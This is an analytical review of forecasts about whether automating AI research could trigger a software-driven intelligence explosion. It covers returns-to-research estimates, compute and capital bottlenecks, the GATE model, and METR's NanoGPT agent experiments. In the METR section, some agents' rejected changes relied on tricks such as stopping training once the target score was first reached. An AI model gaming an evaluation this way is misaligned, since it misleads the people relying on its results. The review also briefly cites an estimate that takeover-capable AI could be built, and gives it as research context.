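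### Why full automation is not enough

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how a jump in speed differs from an explosion. In the model, AI does all the research from the start. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18) while the workforce only doubles each time, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress speeds up. AI does all the research in both cases, and the only difference is how fast ideas become harder to find.

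As in Davidson's earlier work, a fizzle can still begin quickly. If the first doubling after automation takes a month and r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly gain that today's AI industry gets from software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

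Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computing for experiments every year, and each increase in scale opened up easy improvements that nobody had looked for. The lower range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, so it supports a real possibility of an explosion but not a confident prediction.

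They also argue that r need not have fallen far by the time AI takes over the research. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and nothing suggests that software stops improving near their level. Training the first fully capable AI researchers will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so training could still become much more efficient. If this is right, an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives, because researchers will have used up fewer of the possible improvements.

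### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly the loop could gather speed. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research and give an r of about 1.39. The calculation goes as follows:

- The difference λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of the software level takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, much as in the fastest case of the earlier worked example.
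- For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.

The total time is then

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the end, the software level has risen 512-fold and the last doubling has taken about 15 days. At that rate, progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

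This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it assumes the automated workforce starts at today's pace, without the jump that millions of additional researchers should bring. If the first doubling took one month, as it might under Eth and Davidson's guess, the pace would rise tenfold from that faster starting pace in less than four months.

The other assumptions, including the high λ, are more generous. Halving both λ and β would leave r at 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months (own calculation).

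The result is even more sensitive to the assumption that r stays constant. If r instead fell steadily to zero at a limit of 10^13 times the starting level, the rule used earlier for Davidson's model, and λ were still 1.40, the growth rate would peak at about six times its starting value after about 20 months and then decline. For progress to become ten times faster under the same rule, the limit would have to be about 10^17 times the starting level (own calculation).

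Chan and colleagues say their result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck emerges. For two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for r includes values below 1. They add that economists have tested growth equations of this kind on rates of a few per cent a year, and that these may not hold for the enormous amounts of research labour in an intelligence explosion.

### What a doubling of software is worth

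The 17-month calculation also relies on the doubtful step E = kA, which converts software gains one for one into research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that better AI adds to research: capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing yields on tasks AI already does. Efficiency gains are like adding more automated researchers, so a one-for-one conversion is natural for them. Once AI can do every task, its share cannot rise further, so the doubt is about how much research effort is gained when AI researchers get better at those tasks.

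Progress can accelerate even if doubling software less than doubles research effort. With r at 1.39, each doubling must raise research effort by at least 65 per cent (own calculation). But Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r measure how efficiently companies can train models, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run them. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

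Greenblatt's estimate shows how much the conversion matters. In a discussion of the essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, he put the feasibility of a software-only singularity at roughly 50 per cent. He counted only a loop strong enough to raise effective compute at least 500-fold above its existing trend, which is about five years of algorithmic progress. His reasoning started from four rough estimates:

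- Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 3 to 4 a year.
- The computing available for research grows fourfold a year.
- Research labour grows 1.6-fold a year. The workforce doubles after an adjustment for quality, and a penalty for working in parallel reduces the gain.
- With a tenth of the computing, researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly. This gives computing a weight of 0.4 in research (the logarithm of 2.5 to base 10) and leaves 0.6 for labour.

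Greenblatt's first calculation from these numbers contained an error, which a commenter corrected. In the corrected calculation, total research input grows by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3, each year. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, r is ln 3.5 / ln 2.3, or about 1.5, when labour and computing grow together. With the chips fixed, only labour grows, and its weight of 0.6 reduces r to 0.9, just below the threshold.

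This figure still assumes a one-for-one conversion. Davidson replied that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about two doublings of research labour, because it makes AI smarter as well as cheaper to run. That would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8, and Greenblatt moved his estimate to about 60 per cent. The same historical record can therefore put the loop slightly below the threshold or far above it, depending on the conversion rate. The factor of two comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, so it is weak support for a conclusion that depends heavily on it.

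### Whether human data would run short

The growth law also leaves out data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may be unable to write useful examples for AI that outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this by training models on whether their own attempts succeed. AI research suits this method because an AI can test a change and see fairly soon whether it helped. Feedback in a field such as biology can be slow, noisy and expensive, so a software loop might produce superb AI researchers well before superb biologists.

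Patel raised a related objection in the interview. He argued that much of the recent improvement in AI comes from a data industry worth tens of billions of dollars that collects the judgement of human experts, and that a loop running inside a data centre could not replace those experts. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thinks the training tasks have improved mainly because researchers have learned which tasks to build and because AI now does much of the building. Patel replied that oil makes up only about 1.5 per cent of world output, but the economy would stop without it.

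Patel's reply is fair, because a small share of spending doesn't show that an input is dispensable. Greenblatt's stronger point is that experts may not have to supply examples from every field, because models trained on varied tasks that require learning on the job could pick up an unfamiliar profession as they worked in it. Both treated the extent of this transfer as an open empirical question. Patel had been sceptical, but he came away thinking Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up is plausible.

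### When a single jump would be enough

Greenblatt expects full automation around 2030 or 2031, and his median forecast in the interview was four or five years of AI progress in the year after that. Part of past progress came from growth in computing power, so he roughly estimates that matching five years of it without similar growth would take eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. At a three- to fourfold improvement per year, that means 13 to 16 doublings in one year, or one every 23 to 29 days (own calculation). Eth and Davidson's starting pace of one doubling every month or two is too slow for this, so the forecast requires either a bigger initial jump or a loop that keeps accelerating.

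A smaller speed-up could still have large consequences. Greenblatt and Mallen consider whether developers could build AI capable of taking over the world before AI labour has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They think there is about a 75 per cent chance that this is feasible, provided that AI better than the top human experts arrives before 2040. That is higher than Greenblatt's figure for a software-only singularity because it includes other routes. Automation might speed up research only temporarily, but AI could still become capable of takeover before the speed-up ends.

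## The case that compute and capital set the pace

The estimates so far all depend on how much progress AI research can make with the chips it already has. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett developed the main opposing view at Epoch AI. They argue that AI needs ever more chips to keep improving, and that only a growing economy can pay for them.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett say they expect AI to speed up economic growth mostly by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, with the proceeds going into more chips, factories and other capital. They expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and they think growth could become at least ten times as fast as it is today.

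### Ideas and experiments

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a software singularity is about as likely as not if research effort is the only input to progress. Erdil and Barnett think this condition is probably false. In the model they prefer, research also needs data from experiments, which require compute, so an AI workforce growing on a fixed stock of chips would end up waiting for more chips. AI could speed up chipmaking too, but only once companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and in the industries that serve it.

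Erdil and Barnett's main evidence from AI itself is that, among the kinds of software they considered, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. That fits the idea that experiments produce the progress. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that investors put a lot of money into AI and companies spent it on researchers and chips at the same time. They accept that this pattern cannot show how well thinking could replace experiments.

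Erdil and Barnett turn to other industries for evidence, such as US manufacturing, where they cite an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. They think a value that low in AI research would end a software-only loop before software became ten times more efficient. They also note that programming libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, AI coding tools have automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating science. This is weaker evidence, because Davidson's 2023 equations also imply only a small gain while AI does a small share of the work. Erdil and Barnett call the evidence low in quality and do not rule out that AI research is an exception, but by default they consider a software-only singularity unlikely.

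### Why ordinary jobs might go first

Erdil and Barnett also dispute that AI will automate research before it automates everything else. They took the 14 tasks that O*NET, a US occupational survey, lists for medical scientists, and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of computers.

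AI that could do all the work of research would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with people, manage long projects and handle physical objects. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI with these abilities could already do most other jobs, so they expect automation to reach a large share of the general workforce before it takes over research.

This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research. Improving a training algorithm doesn't require preparing tissue samples, and Chan and colleagues expect early automation of AI research partly because the work is mostly digital. Managing long projects and coordinating with others are more serious obstacles, since AI research requires both. But once AI can do these things, few physical tasks will remain to slow AI research.

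Another argument is that a company looking for revenue would mostly sell its AI as ordinary labour rather than research labour. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and development and a similar amount to public research, together about a fifth of the total. Increases in capital per worker account for about half. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Much of the benefit of research goes to others, which further weakens a company's incentive to use its AI for research.

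These figures describe research by a slowly growing number of people, so they give little idea of what would happen if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold. Some of the effects attributed to capital may also come from research, because new technology helps keep added capital profitable. The economic value of research is also separate from the speed of AI progress, since AI software research could be a tiny part of the world economy and still determine how capable AI becomes.

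A review of full-automation models by the economists Trammell and Korinek gives some support to the broader economic argument. In these models, automating production alone dramatically raises the growth rate, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not cause it unless production were also automated.

Erdil and Barnett call their scenario a "general automation explosion". It would be easy to notice because several waves of automation would disrupt labour markets and change public opinion before growth became explosive. A software explosion could begin inside one company while most people still had their usual jobs.

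### Takeoff through investment in GATE

*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, simulates the world economy and makes takeoff depend on investment. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, chips, other capital, software research and hardware research. The planner also divides the available computing between training larger models and running existing ones. It aims to maximize people's satisfaction from consumption over time, giving later years less weight.

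As in Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as effective training compute grows. Longer thinking can partly make up for less training, and with the default settings, a hundredfold increase in inference compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute. As AI takes over tasks, output rises and the planner can invest more in chips and research, which allow AI to take over more tasks.

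Software research follows the growth law, except that effort is measured in money:

software growth rate = θ × S^(−0.32) × I^0.14

S is the software level, I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant. The exponent 0.32 is GATE's default value for β (φ in GATE's notation). Returns to spending are the ratio of the exponents, 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44.

That value looks far too low for a software singularity, but it is low because of how *GATE* converts spending into labour. *GATE* starts with a λ of about 0.4, estimated from human work on the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplies this by 0.35 because it estimates that a 1 per cent increase in spending buys only 0.35 per cent more research labour. Without that adjustment, returns would be 0.4/0.32, or 1.25, the same as Davidson's central estimate in 2023. The adjustment makes sense while companies compete for a limited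 supply of researchers, but much less sense once a company can expand its research force by buying chips or improving its software.

With returns of 0.44, software eventually grows less than half as fast as spending on software research. Maintaining the simulation's initial software growth of 70 per cent a year would require spending to grow by 160 per cent a year, with both rates continuously compounded (own calculation). A ceiling on software progress slows growth further. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the 2025 level in GATE's parameter table and 100,000 times in the accompanying text, both far below the 10^13 that Davidson and colleagues guessed. With the lower ceiling, once software has improved a hundredfold, a given research effort produces half the growth it would without a ceiling.

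Expanding the supply of chips takes time, and doing it quickly is expensive. GATE cites a study of 635 chip factories that took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. Under GATE's cost formula, each chip costs 3.75 times as much if new computing equal to half the existing stock is installed within a year as it would if expansion were very slow, and ten times as much if the new computing equals the whole stock (own calculation).

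Better chip designs also spread slowly in GATE, which assumes that existing computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete at 30 per cent a year. If new chips suddenly became twice as good and spending stayed the same, the world's computing stock would take about 2.3 years to gain half of the eventual benefit (own calculation).

GATE also assumes that one AI worker on the hardest tasks needs 10^24 operations a year, about as many as 30 Nvidia H100 chips can perform. All the computing that GATE allots to running AI in 2025 would support only 10,000 of these workers (own calculation), whereas Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone could run 20 million AI researchers. GATE bases its figure on an estimate of the human brain's computation, multiplied by 10 to 100. The token counts behind Chan and colleagues' figure are probably a better guide, despite their weaknesses.

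GATE differs most from a software-only takeoff in having no direct link from better AI to faster AI research. AI helps only by making the economy richer, which leaves the planner with more money to spend on research. To represent AI researchers, a user would have to change the research parameters by hand. The tasks in GATE are those of the economy as a whole, so its equations do not match the description in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in which AI takes over research task by task.

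After full automation in GATE, the economy can accumulate AI labour as it does machinery. Growth then tends to level off at a high rate, whereas in a software singularity the growth rate keeps rising. Growth levels off largely because of how GATE is built. The model holds all technology outside AI constant. According to the GATE paper, letting AI improve that technology would often make growth reach infinity at a finite date, which the model's optimisation method cannot easily handle. The model also calculates in one-year steps, which are too coarse for software that doubles every month. GATE is therefore useful for studying how investment could drive a takeoff, but it does not test whether software could do so alone.

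### How weak loops combine

A newer model, presented in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), restores the missing link between AI and research. It treats research as a network of sectors in which progress in one raises productivity in others. In this technological feedback loop, for example, better software makes chip research more productive, and better chips do the same for software research. In the economic feedback loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

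The growth law yields a simple version of this condition, less general than their model but enough to illustrate it. The amount of AI labour in the world depends on three things:

AI labour = software level × computing per dollar × spending on chips

Let spending on chips rise in proportion to world output, and let the number of human workers stay constant. AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_Y in the production of goods and services, and human and AI inputs combine by simple multiplication. The returns to AI labour are r_S in software research and r_H in hardware research. On a steady growth path, 1 per cent more AI labour leads to r_S f_S per cent better software and r_H f_H per cent more computing per dollar. It also leads to f_Y per cent more output, once other capital has grown to match. All three gains add to AI labour, so growth accelerates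 when

r_S f_S + r_H f_H + f_Y > 1

The condition requires each round of improvement to add proportionally more AI labour than the round before. If AI does only software research, this reduces to r_S f_S > 1, the usual requirement for a software singularity. If AI does all of production but no research, the sum is 1 and growth is steady, much like the plateau in GATE. Any AI contribution to research would then make growth accelerate.

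Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves can sustain each other. In a two-sector example, AI does all software research, where returns are 0.6, and 15 per cent of hardware research, where returns are 3.6 (Davidson's 2023 figure after the allowance for equipment). The software loop then has a strength of 0.6 and the hardware loop 0.15 × 3.6, or 0.54. Both are below 1, so neither can keep itself going. If AI labour rises by 10 per cent, the software loop alone adds 6 per cent in the next round, then 3.6 and then 2.2, and the total gain levels off near 25 per cent. With both loops running, the combined strength is 1.14, and the same 10 per cent rise leads to gains of 11.4 per cent in the next round, then 13.0 and then 14.8.

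The table shows how high software returns must be for growth to accelerate once AI does all software research and some of the other work. Each column uses a different value for the returns to AI labour in hardware research. Davidson's estimates imply 3.6 for the longer historical record and 3.0 for more recent years. The value of 1.0 is a deliberately pessimistic case.

| AI's share of tasks in hardware research and production | Software returns needed if r_H = 3.6 | If r_H = 3.0 | If r_H = 1.0 |
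|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

These thresholds come from the simple condition above (own calculation). They matter because Eth and Davidson's range for software returns on fixed chips, 0.5 to 2, extends well below 1. Much of the lower part of that range would still permit an explosion if AI did even a tenth of the work elsewhere and hardware returns stayed near their historical level.

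Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report a similar result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5 per cent automation in other sectors, produces a mathematical singularity within six years. This suggests that the software loop might need only modest automation in the rest of the economy.

The simple condition leaves out the limit that tasks still needing people place on output. With GATE's default values, unlimited AI labour would raise output about threefold if it covered half of all tasks, about 45-fold if it covered 90 per cent, and about 2,000-fold if it covered 99 per cent (own calculation, with other capital held fixed and displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks).

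Each time the unautomated share halves, the ceiling roughly triples. This helps explain why Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. If the unautomated share halved once a year, the ceiling would roughly triple every year. For the ceiling's growth to accelerate, each halving has to take less time than the last. This would happen even if the unautomated share fell by a steady five percentage points a year, because going from 40 to 20 per cent would take four years and going from 20 to 10 would take two. But if automation stalled with a few per cent of tasks left, growth would slow as output approached the ceiling.

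### How long the capital loops take

The combined condition determines whether growth accelerates but not how soon. Experimental compute is currently growing three- to fourfold a year, according to Erdil and Barnett, so it doubles every six to eight months, about as fast as software has been improving. Most of that growth has to come from higher spending, because GATE puts the improvement in computing per dollar at only 27.5 per cent a year.

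Spending cannot keep rising so quickly for long. GATE starts with world output of $110 trillion and investment in computing of $200 billion a year, based on what major AI companies spent in 2024. Davidson's 2023 model capped spending on AI computing at 10 per cent of world output, which on GATE's figures is $11 trillion, or 55 times the starting investment. If total AI computing grew three- to fourfold a year and chips kept improving at GATE's rate, spending would reach that cap roughly three and a half to five years after 2024 (own calculation). A shortage of factories or electricity before then would bring the slowdown forward.

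After that, computing could grow only as fast as chips improved and the economy expanded. At GATE's rate of chip improvement and 3 per cent economic growth, it would double about every 27 months, three to six times as long as recent software doubling times of 4.5 to 9 months. Automation could raise both rates, and the hardware and economic loops would then start to accelerate. But they would start from this slower pace, and chip manufacturing would still delay each round.

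### The reply from the software side

People who expect software to be enough can accept that capital matters in the long run, but they dispute that it has to come first. If automation shortened software's doubling time to one or two months, as Eth and Davidson guess, and it stayed there, software could double 12 to 24 times in the two years needed to build one chip factory. Even their fizzle case, with r at 0.7, allows a 30-fold improvement in the first year. On these numbers, AI could become far more capable before the investment that Erdil and Barnett describe paid off.

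The financial argument is also weaker for AI companies than for the economy as a whole. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Research need not be more profitable than selling AI labour for them to do this. They could sell most of their computing to customers and still run a very large research workforce on the rest, and they would keep at least some of the benefit as better models of their own.

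None of this addresses the point about experiments, because both the 12 to 24 doublings and the 30-fold improvement assume that more AI labour keeps producing more research on the same chips. If the AI researchers run out of chips to test their ideas on, they will have to wait for the new factory.

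## The case for a narrow or temporary acceleration

Even with enough chips, a software feedback loop might improve only some AI abilities, or run quickly for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. They judge that today's loop is too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger, and they think acceleration in a narrow set of abilities is more likely in the near term than general acceleration.

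### Better at research without being better at everything

The growth law treats AI's ability as a single quantity, so software that makes AI a better researcher also makes it a better accountant or nurse. Cunningham and colleagues split this quantity into narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into research, so the condition for software progress to accelerate does not depend on the broad ones. AI could therefore improve algorithms at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

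AI could surpass people at improving algorithms without surpassing them in the many practical fields, such as biology, that lack plentiful data. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and ordinary scaling might be enough for AI to do the same at improving algorithms.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate then depends on the passthrough, the percentage by which they rise when the software level rises by 1 per cent. If the passthrough is constant, they accelerate whenever software does, but if it shrinks fast enough, they don't. Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in the software level raises software's growth rate by 0.2 per cent but lowers the passthrough by 0.3 per cent. After the software level has doubled ten times, software is growing four times as fast as at the start, but the passthrough has fallen to an eighth of its original value, so broad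 capabilities are growing half as fast as at the start (own calculation).

Some evidence counts against a shrinking passthrough. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, have risen by a roughly constant amount each time training compute has grown by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that capabilities respond to better software about as strongly as they used to. But benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to score, so the index could miss a slowdown in the work that the narrow scenario concerns.

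A narrow acceleration could still change a lot. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the line between narrow and broad is a strong simplification, and that AI might improve quickly at most tasks with answers a computer can check, such as coding and much of mathematics. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow. This would do less to strengthen the economic feedback loop, which needs AI that raises output across many kinds of work.

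### Why a spurt could end

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", periods of acceleration that end when the improved part stops mattering or cannot improve further.

Suppose that training a model takes two processes and that their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

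1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When A₁ and A₂ are both 1, A is 0.5. If AI raises A₂ to 10 while A₁ stays at 1, A rises to about 0.91, a gain of 82 per cent. Raising A₂ another tenfold, to 100, increases A only to 0.99. A cannot exceed 1 however much the second process improves, because the first process has not improved.

This also weakens the feedback. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but once A₂ has reached 10 the same improvement adds only 0.09 per cent (own calculation). Further gains in A₂ then hardly improve the next model, which is the AI that does the research. The acceleration fades unless AI also speeds up work on the first process. If people keep improving that process at their usual pace, overall progress returns to roughly that pace, from a higher level of efficiency.

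Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that uses Gemini models to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. The agent sped up one important kernel, a small program that carries out a heavy calculation on the chip, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that (own calculation). The agent also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing, a saving which is valuable at Google's scale but happens only once.

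A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. Code that runs at 50 per cent of the hardware's maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast, whereas the total computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of hundreds. How long a spurt lasts therefore depends on which kinds of research AI helps with. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking a result takes little computing, such as making a finished model cheaper to run or getting more out of it with better prompts and tools. They expect smaller boosts in the design of new architectures, which researchers can test properly only with expensive training runs.

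### Apples within reach

In both mechanisms, AI can keep improving its own part of the work until further improvements add little value or are no longer possible. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) consider AI that can make only certain kinds of improvement from the start. They compare it to a robot that picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches.

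Let q be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x the money spent on people and y the money spent on robots. Per unit of money, people find unpicked apples at rate h and robots find low ones at rate a. The share of apples still on the tree is then

q e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) e^(−hx)

The first term counts the low apples, which people and the robot can both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach. In this illustration, the robot can reach 30 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (h = 0.1 and a = 1, own calculation).

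| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by robots alone | Picked with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 26% | 29% | 34% |
| 6 | 45% | 30% | 51% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% | 67% |

Spending the whole budget on robots beats spending it all on people until the budget reaches about 3.4 units. The best mix puts the first 1.35 units into robots and the rest into people.

In the apple-picking model, adding more robots of the same height soon stops yielding more apples. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. Their claim directly challenges the step E = kA, in which doubling the number of AI researchers always doubles the research effort. If the model is right, most of the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues calculate would be searching branches that the first few thousand had already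 picked.

In the apple-picking model, once the robots have finished, people pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the robots arrived. A new AI model therefore gives research a one-time jump without changing the later growth rate. Because companies release new models often and keep improving the tools around them, several such jumps could come in quick succession and look like smooth acceleration.

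An explosion is still possible in this model. Cunningham and Shetty add a version in which the robot grows taller as the harvest increases. Progress then sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the robot's current reach for each gain in height to lead to a larger one. They draw the pre-training tree with most of its fruit near the top, and the prompting and tool design trees with more near the bottom. These sketches are guesses, since nobody has measured how the fruit is distributed.

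As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same note they said about a month. Both figures are rough estimates from scattered examples, so the model needed a more direct test.

### The NanoGPT experiment

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The research organisation METR (2026) reviewed the contest's history in April and counted 77 records, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four were credited jointly to a person and an AI agent. None of the four was a deep idea, but they were much like other recent entries. Four cases are also too few to show that agents produce shallower work than people.

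METR then ran its own agents on the contest and published the results in July as *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026). An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below that budget. In the apple table, the horizon is 3.4, the budget at which people catch up with the robots.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the contest's most prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8 per cent. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind the other records, then raised the model's estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent improvement. METR priced those hours at $150 each and rounded the total to $2,500.

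METR ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic as agents, giving each the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and letting it spend up to $10,000 over five days. Each had 32 H100 chips for experiments, which made up roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were only noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real gains of about 1.5 and 1 per cent respectively. At METR's estimate of human costs, spending $10,000 on people would have produced a gain of about 4 per cent.

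The contest's maintainer reviewed these two models' work and would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, which accounted for 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. The maintainer liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own timing logs, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried some 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. Some of the rejected changes relied on tricks such as stopping when the model first reached the target score.

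The dollar figures are fragile because they depend so heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The flattening of the agents' progress is firmer evidence than the exact horizons. METR thinks a more economical set-up would cut the agents' cost but probably not raise their largest gain. The test may still understate the agents' ability, since the starting record already included work by an AI agent, which left fewer easy improvements to find. It also measured agents working alone, and people assisted by agents might do better than either agents or people alone.

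Cunningham and colleagues take the result to suggest that, after the first few thousand dollars, spending more on inference compute for agents currently adds little to research. That is a reasonable conclusion for one small, heavily optimised program, but it is less certain for the rest of AI research, where there may be many more improvements that no agent has tried to find.

### Whether newer models hit the same wall

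Progress flattens in other long tests too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with people in programming contests that last for days. The agents make their largest gains early, while the people keep learning from feedback, and the ten best people eventually overtake the agents. In *Infrathon* (2026), a test of how well agents can speed up AI infrastructure, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 typically improved their results by only about 2.5 per cent in the second half of a run. But Astra did better with one long run than with several short ones on all six tasks where both were tried, so its later hours still helped.

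Better models do seem to get further before their progress stalls. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results of 153 runs, as of August 2026, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of that gap, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. No model reached the human record. Fable 5 ran for almost nine days, and about half of its improvement came after the first day, which suggests that it had not run out of improvements to find by then.

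These numbers are not comparable with METR's because the scoring and starting point differed. The runs also varied greatly in length, and a model might have learned some of the public human solutions during training. Even so, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 suggests that a horizon measured in July is a poor guide to models released soon afterwards.

When an AI agent's research progress stalls, the cause may be partly its working conditions rather than the model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent through a long research project on model design. After quick early gains, the agent proposed plausible variations that almost never helped, and it recovered only when the researchers widened the range of changes it could make. A single case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to expect some plateaus to end without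 a more capable model.

### Whether narrow progress would stay narrow

In the narrow scenario, whatever AI discovers while optimising algorithms helps mainly with more optimisation. Cunningham and colleagues themselves doubt that this would last. An AI working to improve benchmark scores might find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Such a method would address the shortage of data that held broad capabilities back, and a narrow acceleration could then quickly become general.

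The NanoGPT contest offers a partial precedent for a narrow contest on a tiny model producing a widely used method. In October 2024 it produced Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training), which cut the contest's training time by 21 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty report that developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

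However, Muon reduced the compute needed for training, not the need for data from messy fields, and humans invented it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 36 long AI research tasks and found that their best solutions mostly adapted or combined established techniques and rarely introduced new methods. Today's agents therefore look unlikely to make the kind of discovery required. But a single one could be enough, and mostly ordinary results so far are a poor guide to how often a rare one will occur once AI is running far more experiments.

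## Whether the returns to software research are high enough

Even if AI improves at every kind of task and has all the chips it needs for experiments, software progress will slow if new ideas become harder to find too quickly. In the simplest model, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. Most of their central estimates are close enough to 1 that a different choice of data can move the estimate across that threshold.

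### How to estimate r

Estimating r requires records of software efficiency and of the research effort that produced it, plus the growth law to connect them. Efficiency is usually measured by the computing needed to reach a given result, so if new software needs half as much, the software level has doubled. People have measured research effort by counting authors, papers, employees and tests.

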